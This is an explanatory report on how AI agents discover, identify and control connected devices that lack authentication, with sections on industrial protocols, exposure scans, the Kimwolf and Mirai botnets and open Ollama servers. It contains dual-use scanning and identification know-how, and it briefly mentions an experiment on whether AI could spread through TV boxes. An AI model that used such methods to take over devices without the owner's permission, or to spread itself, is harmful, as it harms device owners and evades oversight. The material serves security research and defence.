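# AI agents that find and take control of unauthenticated connected devices

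## Connected devices, AI agents and missing authentication

A connected device is a physical product with built-in software and a network connection, such as a speaker, a security camera, the controller that runs a building's heating, or a machine on a factory floor. People operate these devices by sending them commands over a network, often from a phone app. Some devices carry out any command they receive without checking who sent it. Taking advantage of that used to require technical skill or a program written for the particular device. Now a person can give a plain instruction to an AI agent, which is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal. The agent can search a network for devices, work out what they are and how they take commands, and operate them.

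Such products are usually called the Internet of Things, or IoT. *VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 18.5 billion connected devices in 2024, growth of 14% in 2025 and a projection of more than 39 billion by 2030. Such counts depend on what is included, and NIST, the US government's standards institute, acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Internet of Things has no single accepted definition. NIST does define an individual IoT device, and Congress wrote that definition into a 2020 law. Its current wording, in *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), requires at least one network connection and at least one sensor or actuator, a part that measures or changes something in the physical world. The definition excludes laptops, phones and servers as conventional information technology.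 It also excludes the household router, which Fagan and colleagues treat as equipment that connected products use. The router still matters because it controls which messages reach the other devices.

### One household's network

In a home with a router, a speaker, a camera, a TV box and a laptop, the router gives each of the other four an address, a number that other devices use to send it messages. Together the devices form a local network, and on most home networks any device can send messages directly to any other. Usually only the router's address is visible from the internet, and the router discards incoming messages that aren't part of an exchange started by a device inside the network, unless its settings make an exception. A camera can therefore be fully accessible to the laptop but unreachable from the internet.

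One device may run several services, which are programs that answer requests, at a single address. The camera might have one service that sends live video and another that offers a page for changing its settings. A port is the number that marks which service a message is for. A protocol is the set of rules that both sides follow for the form and order of their messages. Some protocols are public standards, such as the one that carries web pages, and manufacturers invent others for their own devices. An interface is the set of requests through which other software can read or control the device.

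| Device | A service it might offer | Typical requests in the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Settings page | List the devices on the network; change the Wi-Fi password |
| Speaker | Music control | Play, pause, set the volume, report the current song |
| Camera | Live video, settings page | Send the picture; turn the lens; change the login |
| TV box | Remote control, maintenance service | Open an app; install software |
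| Laptop | Often none | It mostly sends requests to the others |

The maker's phone app is a layer on top of the device's programming interface. When someone taps the pause button, the app sends a pause request, and other software can send the same request without the app. Some products enforce their restrictions only in the graphical interface. *CWE-306*, the entry on missing authentication in the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of weaknesses, lists one such product, whose programming interface lacked those restrictions.

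### Three routes for a command

The most direct route is over the local network. The phone and the speaker are on the same Wi-Fi, and the app sends its request straight to the speaker's address. On many products, this works even when the internet connection is down.

A command can also travel through the maker's cloud service. The camera opens a connection to the maker's server and keeps it open. When the owner checks the camera from a train, the app contacts the server, which passes the command down that connection. The router lets the command through because the camera opened the connection. Fagan and colleagues count a server, companion app or hub as part of the product if the product would stop working without it. In their example network, a television reaches its server over the home's ordinary equipment, while a light bulb needs a special gateway to turn its signals into network messages.

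When a device is controlled through the cloud, the server does much of the checking, and the device acts on what the server passes along. An intruder who breaks into the server can therefore reach the devices behind it indirectly. In *ALIoTh*, a design for a team of AI agents that tests connected devices, Pironti, Arena and colleagues (2026) say testers must consider this when they decide what a test should cover.

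Devices can also have maintenance and debug interfaces, which engineers use during development, manufacturing or repair. These often allow more than the owner's app does. Some are electrical contacts on the circuit board. MITRE lists a Bluetooth speaker and a Wi-Fi router whose contacts gave full control of the operating system without authentication. Using these contacts requires physical access, which an agent running on a laptop does not have. Other maintenance interfaces are ordinary network services, which an agent can reach like anything else on the network.

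A device's interfaces may differ in how they check users. A camera may require an account and password for access through the cloud but nothing from a laptop on the same Wi-Fi, so it makes sense to judge the security of each interface separately. A device is unauthenticated if at least one of its interfaces accepts commands or gives out data without checking the sender, even if the others are well protected.

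### Authentication, authorisation and four ways they fail

Authentication means checking who sent a request, and authorisation means checking whether that sender is allowed to make it. If a child logs in to a TV box with a password, the password authenticates the child, while the rule that a child's account cannot buy films is part of authorisation. Engineers shorten the two words to AuthN and AuthZ. *CWE-862*, MITRE's catalogue entry on missing authorisation, discourages plain "auth" because it could mean either.

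People may call a device "unsecured" in four quite different conditions, and what a stranger needs in order to take control differs in each.

If a device has no authentication, a stranger needs only a path to it and some knowledge of its interface to take control. MITRE limits the weakness of missing authentication to functions that require a proven identity or use significant resources. This limit is sensible, because a speaker that lets any guest on the Wi-Fi change the song may be working as intended. MITRE warns that automated searches for missing authentication can raise false alarms over functions meant for everyone. The severity depends on what the open function does, which can range from changing the volume to replacing the device's software. MITRE's real cases include industrial controllers and a safety system for industrial plants, whose communication protocols have no authentication.

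A device with a default password requires a login, but the password is widely known. According to MITRE's *CWE-1392*, makers ship products with preset passwords or keys to simplify manufacturing or installation, and if nobody changes them, an attacker can quickly get past the login at many organisations. Swinea and colleagues add that these credentials are often already public or easy to extract from the device's built-in software. Unlike with an open device, an attacker needs the password, which may be printed in the manual. This extra step makes little difference to the victim, but a survey that looks only for interfaces without a login will miss every device with a default password.

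A system can also confirm a user's identity but fail to check what that user is permitted to do. MITRE's example is a message board that requires a login but then shows any message whose number the user enters, including other people's private messages. The equivalent for the household camera would be a cloud service that confirms that a customer has an account but never checks which cameras belong to that account. The stranger would then need an account, which may require only buying the product.

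The remaining condition is a software flaw that lets a request bypass an otherwise working authentication check, even if the owner has chosen a strong password. MITRE's *Authentication Bypass Using an Alternate Path or Channel* covers one form, in which a product requires authentication but has another path that does not. In a typical case, a service handles logins on one port and, after a successful login, opens a second port that requires no authentication, because the developer assumed that only the person who had just logged in would connect there.

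That last example shows that these categories can overlap. MITRE classifies the alternate path as a special case of missing authentication, which is reasonable because the second port has no check. Other bypasses come from programming errors in the check itself, and someone has to discover those errors before anyone can use them. A product can also have several of these conditions at once. MITRE illustrates both missing authentication and default credentials with OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in industrial products from ten makers.

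An AI agent that operates a speaker with no authentication has found an interface and used it correctly. Getting past a sound password check by exploiting an unknown flaw is much harder, and success at the first task is weak evidence that an agent can do the second.

### How an AI agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. In early attempts to use one for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), the model proposed a command, and a person ran it and reported the result. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the change since then through 81 papers, two from 2023 and 37 from 2025. Agents no longer need that person because they give the model tools it can call, feedback from those tools and a memory that lasts through the task. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent briefly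 as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Suppose the owner of the household tells an agent on the laptop that the music is too loud. The harness, the software around the model, passes this goal to the model with a description of the available tools. The model plans to find the speaker, find out how it takes commands and lower the volume. It then writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to run a particular program. The harness runs the program and adds the output, perhaps a short list of addresses, to the model's input, which the model uses to produce the next step. If the speaker rejects a request because the volume was in the wrong form, the error message is added too, so the model can correct the mistake on the next attempt. The loop stops when the music is quieter, when the model needs an answer from the owner, or when the agent reaches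 a preset limit. *Building effective agents*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a maximum number of rounds as a common limit.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment, meaning where the agent runs and what it can access from there. The environment often determines whether an agent can reach a connected device. The agent on the laptop can send messages to the speaker directly, while the same agent on a server elsewhere would need a way through the router or the maker's cloud.

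Scanning scripts did part of this work long before language models existed. A script contacts a list of addresses and ports, compares each reply with stored patterns and reports the matches. It is fast, costs little to run and follows the same rules every time. When a reply matches no pattern, a simple script can only record it as unknown. This happens often with connected devices because the products vary so much. Swinea and colleagues observe that existing test systems often depend on fixed rules or on settings for one environment, and that security staff need considerable work to adapt them to another. An agent can look for documentation that explains an unknown reply and choose its next request accordingly. In the design by Pironti and colleagues, the planning agent reconsiders when one approach fails and may turn to a different device, using any information gained from the failed attempt.

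Agents are more flexible, but Anthropic notes that they cost more to run than simpler systems and that their errors can compound, since each step builds on the one before. Agents and scripts are used together more often than as alternatives. An agent can call a scanner as a tool, so the script gathers the replies and the model selects what to do about them.

### Find, identify, learn, control

To operate an unfamiliar device, an agent has to do four things:

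1. Find the device, by establishing which addresses on the network are in use and which services they offer.
2. Identify it, by inferring the make, model and software from how it answers.
3. Learn the interface, from the maker's documentation if there is any, and otherwise from the software, traffic or responses that the agent can observe.
4. Control the device, by sending requests and checking that they had the intended effect.

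In practice, the agent doesn't always follow these steps in order. If a request fails in the last step, the agent may have misidentified the device model and need to return to identification.

These steps overlap with a penetration test, which He and colleagues divide into reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement and reporting. Finding and identifying the device are part of reconnaissance. If the device is unauthenticated, the later steps differ from a penetration test because there is no authentication to bypass. Most of the difficulty is then in learning how to send commands the device will accept, a problem that legitimate programmers also face when a device is badly documented.

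An owner who wants a Sonos speaker to start playing at seven each morning needs all four steps, as do an intruder and a tester hired to examine a company's cameras. Pironti and colleagues assume that the tester's client provides an inventory with the make, model and software version of every device, which completes much of the first two steps. In their design, the planner scores each possible action by multiplying its chance of success by its impact, then subtracting a penalty for risks such as disrupting a service. A single number sets the weight of the penalty. A careful tester would raise it, while an intruder unconcerned about damage could lower it and run the same system.

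The three differ in whether the sender has permission, which the messages may not show. A request to lower the volume can be identical whoever sends it. A device's software uses authentication and authorisation to tell permitted requests from others. Without them, permission depends only on facts outside the software, such as who owns the speaker or what the tester's contract covers, and the agent often has to rely on what its user says about those facts.

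## Why devices accept commands from anyone, and how many do

Many devices don't check who is sending a command because their designers assumed that everything on the local network was trustworthy. The designers of a household speaker, for example, reason that the router blocks outsiders and the Wi-Fi requires a password, so any request over the Wi-Fi must come from someone the owner has let in. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems*, write that this assumption is common in smart-home design. They say it makes devices simpler to find and control, but also lets anyone who gets onto the network control them.

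The assumption fails when something on the network acts for somebody else, such as a guest's phone with a malicious app, an infected laptop or an AI agent following a stranger's instructions. It also fails if the owner sets the router to let in requests from the internet, perhaps to watch a camera from work. Anyone on the internet can then send commands to a device that has no check of its own.

Factories and power stations relied on the same idea long before smart homes existed. Nawrocki, Schmidt and Wählisch (2019) explain in *Uncovering Vulnerable Industrial Control Systems from the Internet Core* that engineers designed industrial protocols for "walled gardens", closed networks that outsiders could not reach, and later adapted many of them to run over the internet. In *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) consider it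 pragmatic to defend the edge of the network, since changing the equipment may cost too much. But they warn that this creates a single point of failure, because an intruder who gets past the edge finds defenceless devices.

### Why manufacturers keep the assumption

Authentication adds work during setup, when a frustrated customer may return the product. If a speaker accepts commands from any phone on the Wi-Fi, the family and their guests can use it immediately, and nobody calls the maker about a forgotten password. Authentication can be simple, though. With Philips Hue lighting, the owner must press a button on the hub before a new app can control the lights, which shows that someone is physically present. But the button has to be within reach, and someone has to press it for every new app.

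Compatibility is another reason devices accept commands from anyone. When a shared standard has no login, one company's app can control another company's television without an arrangement between the two. To add authentication, competing brands must agree on how a device recognises an approved app and how an owner withdraws approval. Matter, a recent standard for smart homes, is an attempt at such an agreement and includes secure setup and encryption. Ganiuly and colleagues caution that a product can comply with a standard and still be insecure, for instance because it keeps supporting older methods.

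Makers of the cheapest devices have little money for any of this. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), unofficial Android TV boxes sell for $40 to $400 under many obscure brand names but rely on a handful of circuit board designs with no discernible authentication. One omission can recur across dozens of brands. Buyers in a shop can't see whether a device checks who is sending it commands, so a maker who pays to add that check gains little over one who doesn't. The legal duties that might change this are recent. Hardware adds to the cost. Swinea and colleagues point out that strong encryption can need more computing power than a small device has, and that makers seldom update the built-in software. Some update mechanisms don't verify where an update came from, so an attacker can use them to install altered software.

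Old designs also stay in use for decades. Modicon developed Modbus in 1979, and it is still one of the most widely used industrial protocols (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, *All that Glitters is not Gold*, 2025). To replace it, a plant would have to change its controllers and everything that communicates with them. Rodda and Mavroudis add that industrial controllers must run continuously for years and respond within predictable times, so ordinary computers with better security cannot simply take their place. The two researchers also found devices running software with critical flaws that had been public for years, and they suspect that owners avoid updates because updates mean downtime.

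### What an open interface gives away

The table covers the main families of open interface and assumes that each has no authentication at all.

| Open interface | What a stranger can read | What a stranger can change |
|---|---|---|
| Home media and lighting | Device names, the current song, which lights are on | Music, volume, lights |
| Camera video and settings | Live picture, often sound | Direction of the lens, login, recording |
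| Message broker (MQTT) | Readings and commands from all connected devices | Commands that those devices carry out |
| Android debug access | Files and apps on the device | Any software on the device |
| Building control (BACnet) | Temperatures, schedules, equipment status | Heating, ventilation, lighting |
| Industrial control (Modbus) | Values in a controller's memory | Those values, and so pumps, valves and motors |

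Media and lighting interfaces mostly pose a nuisance risk. UPnP, a home-networking standard that many media players support, defines commands for starting a track or changing the volume, and its basic form requires no login. An intruder can also learn from the devices' replies which products a household owns.

Cameras commonly send video through a standard streaming protocol in which the password is optional. If nobody sets one, anyone who can connect to the camera can watch. Finding such cameras used to require a lot of manual sorting. Rodda and Mavroudis note that companies that scan the internet now use machine learning to classify pictures and sound from open webcams, microphones and remote desktops.

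A message broker is a server that passes messages between devices, and MQTT is a common protocol for it. A thermometer in a greenhouse publishes its readings under a topic, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them. Commands to open a vent travel the same way. One open broker can therefore expose a whole installation, including devices that have no open interface of their own. A broker that requires a login can still expose devices if it lets each customer see everyone's topics. The cloud service for DJI's Romo robot vacuums had a similar authorisation failure.

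The debug access in the table is Android Debug Bridge, a maintenance interface that lets someone elsewhere on the network reconfigure a device and replace its software. Krebs on Security reported that Benjamin Brundage, who founded a company that tracks abuse of home internet connections, bought several popular models of unofficial TV box and found that virtually all of them came from the factory with the interface switched on. Such a box accepts connections without authentication and gives anyone who connects full administrative control. An intruder can use it as a general-purpose computer inside the home and reach other devices from it.

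BACnet connects heating, lighting and security equipment from different makers in offices and other large buildings. Modbus is simpler. A program reads or writes numbered locations in a controller's memory, and the controller acts on the values stored there. Modbus has neither authentication nor encryption. It also doesn't label the locations, so a stranger who can write to location 40 may not know whether it starts a fan or opens a valve.

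Commands sent with that knowledge can have physical effects. *ICSLure* (2025) describes a decoy industrial network for studying intruders. In a test, Modbus commands switched a controller's outputs and made the connected turbine fail. The testers already knew the installation, so the result shows what the protocol permits but gives little evidence of how easily an outsider could do the same. During 30 days on the internet, the decoy drew many automated scans and attempts to identify its services.

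Closing off the controller may not be enough either, because operators often supervise machinery through a graphical control screen on another computer. Rodda and Mavroudis found such screens open to the internet too. A person who reaches one can issue commands through it even if they can't reach the controller directly, and the screen usually has the labels that Modbus lacks.

### Counting devices from the internet

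Companies such as Shodan and Censys continually send requests to addresses across the internet and record the replies in databases that others can search. Most counts of exposed devices, meaning devices that anyone on the internet can reach, come from this data.

Rodda and Mavroudis searched Shodan's records for 15 industrial and building protocols and found 68,243 devices, with the largest concentrations in North America and Europe. Mladenov and colleagues searched Censys data for 17 protocols and found about 150,000 addresses in 175 countries. Both teams were looking for the same kind of equipment, but the second count is more than double the first, probably in part because Mladenov and colleagues included fuel-tank gauges and a widely used building system that the other team left out. The search methods also differed. Censys tries every port, while Shodan offers no direct search for many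 industrial protocols, so Rodda and Mavroudis had to rely on usual port numbers and identifying details in the replies, which made devices with unusual settings hard to count.

Both totals count devices whose replies show that they are reachable and use a certain protocol, whether or not they would accept commands from anyone. For Modbus, being reachable is nearly the same as being open, but the 15 protocols in the Shodan study also include OPC UA, which has authentication built in. Researchers cannot test devices by sending commands to other people's machinery, so they usually have to infer from the protocol whether a device is open.

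*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026), a study of automated greenhouses, cites scans that found more than 102,000 MQTT brokers without authentication and more than 18,700 exposed BACnet devices, 60% of them in the United States. These figures are second-hand and cover all industries, not only greenhouses. The paper also gives a count of 179 Modbus devices, but that covers only critical infrastructure, so comparing it with the MQTT figure would make exposed Modbus equipment seem much rarer than it is.

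Scans also count honeypots, which are decoy systems that researchers or security companies set up to attract and record intruders. A good one answers a scanner just as a real controller would. Mladenov and colleagues looked for signs such as known honeypot software, implausibly many open ports, and addresses at hosting companies, where few factories keep their controllers. They classed about 15% of the industrial systems as likely honeypots in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. For some protocols the share reached 92%. These classifications are uncertain, and about a third of the suspected honeypots fell into the low-confidence group. Shodan has its own honeypot label, but Rodda and Mavroudis treat its count as a minimum because the label seems to depend on recognising known decoy software.

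Counting open ports without checking what is running on them is an even cruder error. Mladenov and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Wu and colleagues found 270,283 candidate systems by port number, but only 106,382 of them responded in a way that suggested industrial equipment.

### What lies behind home routers

In a typical home, only the router is visible from the internet, so a scan from outside misses the speaker, camera and TV box behind it, however open they are. To study those devices, researchers need to collect data from inside the home.

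Two older projects recorded smart-home traffic with the help of residents. For *IoT Inspector* (2019), 4,322 people installed a program that recorded traffic from 44,956 smart-home devices made by 53 companies. *Characterizing Smart Home IoT Traffic in the Wild* (Mazhar, 2020) used traffic collected at the routers of more than 200 homes in one American metropolitan area, and reported missing encryption and a need for better rules on what devices may communicate with. Both projects give a good picture of what people own and which servers the products contact, but because they observed only ordinary use, they cannot show whether a device would have obeyed a stranger's command.

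Ganiuly and colleagues tested whether two smart plugs, a light bulb, two cameras and a hub would accept copied commands. All six products had authentication. Each product and its app set up a credential when the owner first paired them, and the app included it in later commands. The researchers recorded commands from the app, then sent copies from another computer on the same network. The products often carried out the copies. The credentials stayed valid after the router restarted or the device received a new address, and each plug's credential stayed the same across 120 commands.

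These results suggest that a temporary visitor to a network could keep control of products that appear to have proper logins. But the sample is small, and the visitor would first have to capture a valid command. The researchers captured commands at the router, a better position than a guest's phone normally has. They also did not decrypt the traffic. They inferred that credentials were reused from timing and other outward features of the traffic, which is weaker evidence than reading the credentials directly.

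The largest study of devices behind home routers came from a crime investigation. A residential proxy service rents out home internet connections, so a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. Software on a phone or TV box in the home relays the traffic, often without the owner's meaningful consent. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, a report from Brundage's company, Synthient, examined Android devices reachable through IPIDEA, one of the biggest such services. It found that 67% accepted debug connections without authentication, at about 6 million internet addresses.

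That is far more than any of the internet scans above found, and those scans would have missed most of these devices. The sample covers only households with proxy software, which comes preinstalled on many of the vulnerable boxes, so the 67% rate doesn't apply to homes or Android devices in general. The number of addresses also overstates the number of devices, because internet providers regularly give homes new addresses. Synthient saw around 12 million addresses a week from a botnet of about 2 million devices. If the same ratio held for the vulnerable devices, 6 million addresses would correspond to about 1 million devices.

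### From Mirai to the TV box botnets

A botnet is a group of infected devices that one operator controls remotely. In 2016, a program called Mirai showed how many household products could end up in one. It searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers, and tried a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords on each. Every device it infected joined the search for more. Its operators used the botnet for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that directed web users to many large sites, made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people.

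Mirai's source code had leaked the month before. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues, 2026) describes countless variants since, and cites Japanese monitoring that recorded more attack traffic in 2024 than in any earlier year, with a substantial portion aimed at connected devices. Mirai depended on default passwords and on devices reachable from the internet, but a more recent botnet, Kimwolf, needed neither.

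Kimwolf spread through residential proxies. These services are supposed to carry customers' traffic out to the internet, and most blocked requests to private addresses inside the home, but many did not check whether a domain name pointed to a private address. Kimwolf's operators used this gap to reach TV boxes and digital photo frames with debug access switched on and install their program. Krebs on Security gives the example of a guest whose phone contains a hidden proxy app. The guest joins the Wi-Fi for a few days, and by the time they leave, the family's photo frame and TV box are infected, although neither was directly reachable from the internet.

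Synthient estimated that Kimwolf had passed 2 million devices by the end of 2025 and that it infected vulnerable devices within minutes of their joining the proxy pool. After one attempt to shut down its control servers, Brundage watched the botnet recover from almost nothing to 2 million devices within a couple of days. Its operators sold denial-of-service attacks and access to victims' internet connections, and took payment for installing other companies' apps.

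Much of the fix depended on the proxy companies. Synthient warned 11 of them in December 2025, and IPIDEA closed the gap on 28 December. Dozens of providers eventually made changes, which helped break Kimwolf into much smaller botnets, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). The changes cut off the route into homes but did not secure the boxes.

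In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada seized infrastructure behind Kimwolf and three other botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, including webcams, video recorders and routers. Tsvetkova (2026), in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*, reported that hundreds of thousands of the devices were in the United States. The four botnets had launched more than 300,000 denial-of-service attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes Kimwolf and an older botnet, Aisuru, to the same operators, but Krebs on Security concluded that different groups probably ran them.

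An infected TV box did not necessarily have an open interface. In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) attributes it to Videostrong, a manufacturer that deliberately built in a backdoor and profited from it. Nobody had to break into those boxes after sale, so requiring a login on the debug interface would not have helped their owners. Renting out home connections remains an attractive business. Later that month The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) reported another TV box botnet with an estimated 100,000 or more devices active each day.

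Kimwolf's growth did not depend on AI, because the boxes were so alike that its operators could use a script to run the same few commands on millions of them. An agent would be more useful against the many products that exist in smaller numbers, each with an interface that no criminal has yet found worth writing a script for. Anthropic has used an experiment on TV boxes to examine a separate question, whether AI could itself spread through such devices.

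### The same pattern in AI software

Software for running language models on one's own computer often makes the same assumption that the network is trusted. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), which presents a honeypot that imitates AI services, argues that carelessness only partly explains why so many model servers are exposed. Developers commonly release this software on the assumption that the network is safe, and leave isolation to whoever installs it. Ray, a system that spreads AI work across many machines, has a control page that its documentation describes as unauthenticated by design, on the assumption that a firewall protects it. Attackers exploited exposed Ray systems in a campaign called ShadowRay.

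Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, is a less clear-cut case. According to Hammouchi and Lenzini, it answers only programs on the same computer by default, but the documented way to share it with several users opens it to every network the computer is on. An owner who wants to use the model from another room may therefore expose it to the internet if nothing else blocks outside connections. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, describe Ollama less precisely as open to the public by default.

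To find out how often this happens, Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, a Chinese service similar to Shodan, for 15 kinds of AI software. By 20 April 2025 they had identified 320,102 publicly reachable services, almost half of them Ollama. They then took a random sample of each kind and sent requests without logging in. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 (80%) responded to at least some of these requests. Three quarters answered a request to list their models, and 57% answered a request to generate text, which would let a stranger use the owner's hardware for free. More than a quarter responded to a request to delete a model.

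Apart from Llamafile, which was about as open as Ollama but had only 39 exposed copies, no other kind of software the team tested responded in more than 17% of cases. If the sample rates hold for all the services found, about 125,000 Ollama servers would have answered strangers, compared with roughly 8,000 services of all the other kinds tested combined. The headline total of 320,102 therefore counts reachable AI services, less than half of which appear to have been unauthenticated.

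Even the total may overstate the number of separate machines. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under a single web domain that used only two internet addresses. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a more recent industry scan of about one million exposed AI services. Such counts will become harder to interpret as researchers deploy more decoys like InferD, which are meant to look like unprotected model servers to a scanner.

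## How an agent finds and identifies devices

In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked an AI agent to find the Sonos speakers he thought he had at home. The agent scanned the addresses on his home network, found the speakers, searched the web for how to control them and offered to try. Karpathy asked it to play music in the study, and the music started. He described this in March on the No Priors podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026), where the interviewer, Sarah Guo, said it had taken about three prompts.

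In the unofficial transcript by Versolexis, Karpathy says that there was "no password protection or anything like that" and that he "just logged in". Since there was no password, he probably meant that the agent connected and the speakers responded, which would make them unauthenticated devices on the local network.

The agent then did the same with his lights. Karpathy calls it a "claw", his word for agents such as OpenClaw that keep running when their user isn't watching. According to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026), it now also runs his heating and cooling, window shades, pool, spa and security functions, and takes instructions over WhatsApp. Karpathy did not give the agent access to his email and calendar, partly for security and privacy reasons.

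An earlier attempt with Lutron lighting may have required more help from Karpathy. Blockchain.News' *How Claude Code Empowers Lutron Home Automation* (2025) summarises a post in which he described how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found the lighting controllers on his Wi-Fi, looked up their documentation and guided him through a secure pairing procedure. The summary is a weak source, but if it is accurate, the Lutron system checked who was connecting, and the agent gained access because Karpathy helped it.

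The Sonos story is one man's recollection, and it leaves out how long the work took and how many attempts failed. Karpathy also told the agent which brand to look for, so it had to confirm a guess, which is easier than identifying an unknown device. But Willison (2026) wrote in July that he kept hearing from people who had used coding agents to reverse-engineer and automate devices in their homes. In September, Ingraham (2026) reported in *'Sonos 27' brings a refreshed UI to the app* that Sonos's next major software update lets AI agents control its systems, so agents may soon not need to work out how to control them.

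### Finding the addresses in use

The agent in Karpathy's house used probing, sending a message to each address and noting which ones replied. According to *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of language models in penetration testing, a tester usually finds out first which addresses are in use, then which ports are open on them, and then what service is behind each open port. Companies scan their own networks in the same way to keep track of their equipment. *Zero Trust in the Context of IoT* (2026), a review of commercial security products, describes scanning as a standard way to list connected devices without installing software on them.

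An agent can also listen. Many speakers, televisions and printers regularly announce their name and services to the whole local network so that phone apps can find them. A program can prompt these announcements by asking all devices at once whether any of them is, say, a media player. This takes only a few messages, and the replies often include the make and model. The drawback is that many devices suppress or disable announcements, as Rameen Mahmood of New York University and colleagues there and at Google point out in a study of device identification, Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues (2025), in *What's on My Network?*

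A third source is the router, which hands out the addresses and keeps a list of the devices that have them. The list often includes a name that each device supplied when it joined. It can also show sleeping devices that would not answer a probe. Reading the list normally requires the router's administrator password. An owner can give the agent this password, but an intruder would have to guess it or try the default.

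How well probing works depends on the number of addresses. A typical home network has 256, of which 254 can be assigned to devices, because one identifies the network and another reaches every device at once. The table assumes 1,000 probes a second and a home with ten devices.

| Search | Probes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every usable address, once | 254 | A quarter of a second |
| 1,000 ports on every usable address | 254,000 | About 4 minutes |
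| 1,000 ports on the ten devices that replied | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| All 65,535 ports on those ten devices | 655,350 | About 11 minutes |
| Every address in one IPv6 subnet, once | 1.8 × 10^19 | About 585 million years |

Real scans can take longer because the scanner has to wait for a reply before it treats an address as unresponsive. A program can still scan a home network in minutes, and checking which addresses are live first avoids most of the work.

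The last row concerns IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, in which a single local network normally has 2^64 addresses. Trying them all would take more than 500,000 years at a million probes a second. An agent therefore has to find devices through their announcements, the router's list or replies to a message addressed to all devices. This isn't yet much of an obstacle in most homes, because devices usually have an older IPv4 address too.

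Ordinary software has done all of this for decades, which may be why research on agents seldom tests it. In the experiments by Swinea and colleagues, the user supplies the device's address and the agent begins with a conventional port scan. Pironti and colleagues assume that the client provides a full inventory. Published results on agents therefore mostly concern what happens after the device has been found.

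### From an address to a make and model

A scanner or an agent has to combine several kinds of clue to identify a device, because its address and open ports aren't enough.

One clue to a device's identity is its hardware address, a number built into each network component. The first part of the address, the prefix, normally shows which company registered it, but that company may have made only the chip. Mahmood and colleagues note that the prefix of Espressif, a chip maker, appears in many unrelated products. Another clue is the banner, a short text that a service sends when a program connects, often with the name and version of its software. If the device has a settings page, the page title may contain the model name. Devices also differ in details such as how they word an error or respond to an unusual request.

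Mahmood and colleagues tested how often some of these clues, each taken alone, identified the brand that a customer would recognise. They used data from the IoT Inspector project, which by then covered more than 60,000 devices in over 6,000 homes, and had experts label 245 of the devices by hand.

| Clue | Devices that had it, out of 245 | Brand correct from this clue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware address prefix | 243 | 18.5% |
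| Announcements on the local network | 72 | 31.9% |
| Software description in web requests | 66 | 7.6% |
| Label typed in by the owner | 51 | 33.3% |
| Name supplied to the router | 35 | 28.6% |

Only one clue was available for nearly every device, and it was usually not enough to identify the device. Better clues were often missing. Fingerbank, a commercial service that looks up such clues in a database, identified only 29% of the devices. A language model has an advantage because it can combine weak clues and use general knowledge, such as that Nest belongs to Google or that a device in regular contact with an Alexa server is probably an Amazon Echo.

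### How accurate language models are

To test this, Mahmood and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to name the vendor from whatever clues were available. It was right for 93% of the 245 devices and for 93% of a separate laboratory collection of 93 devices. Without this training, a language model was right for 62% of the laboratory collection, or 72% when the researchers included worked examples in its input. A simple rule based only on the hardware prefix did as well as the untrained model with examples, at 72%. The rule's score is far above the 18.5% in the table, probably because the rule can learn which brand most often goes with a prefix, even when the prefix belongs to a chip maker.

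The paper's headline figure is higher, at 98.7% across 2,015 vendors, but the 93% on expert labels is a better guide. Other language models produced the labels for the larger test, and its score includes answers that the researchers accepted as plausible on inspection. Only 70.4% matched the label exactly, though that figure understates accuracy because many of the mismatches were harmless, such as "Google" for a device labelled "Nest".

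Even that figure depends on information an agent may not have. The clues included the names of the internet servers each device contacted, which a program can see at the router but an agent on an ordinary laptop usually can't. Accuracy fell to 81% without the server names and to 68% without the hardware prefix. However, an agent can open a settings page or query a service directly, which the models in the study weren't allowed to do. Those models also date from 2024, and today's agents use far more capable ones. The results probably underestimate the accuracy of a current agent in a typical home, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

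An agent also needs to know more than the vendor. Samsung makes both televisions and refrigerators, so an agent trying to change the channel needs to know which it has found. *IoT Device Identification with Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes three levels of detail: the class of device (such as a camera), the make and model, and the individual unit. It adds that devices with identical hardware but slightly different versions of the built-in software remain hard to tell apart. This matters because an update can change which requests a device accepts.

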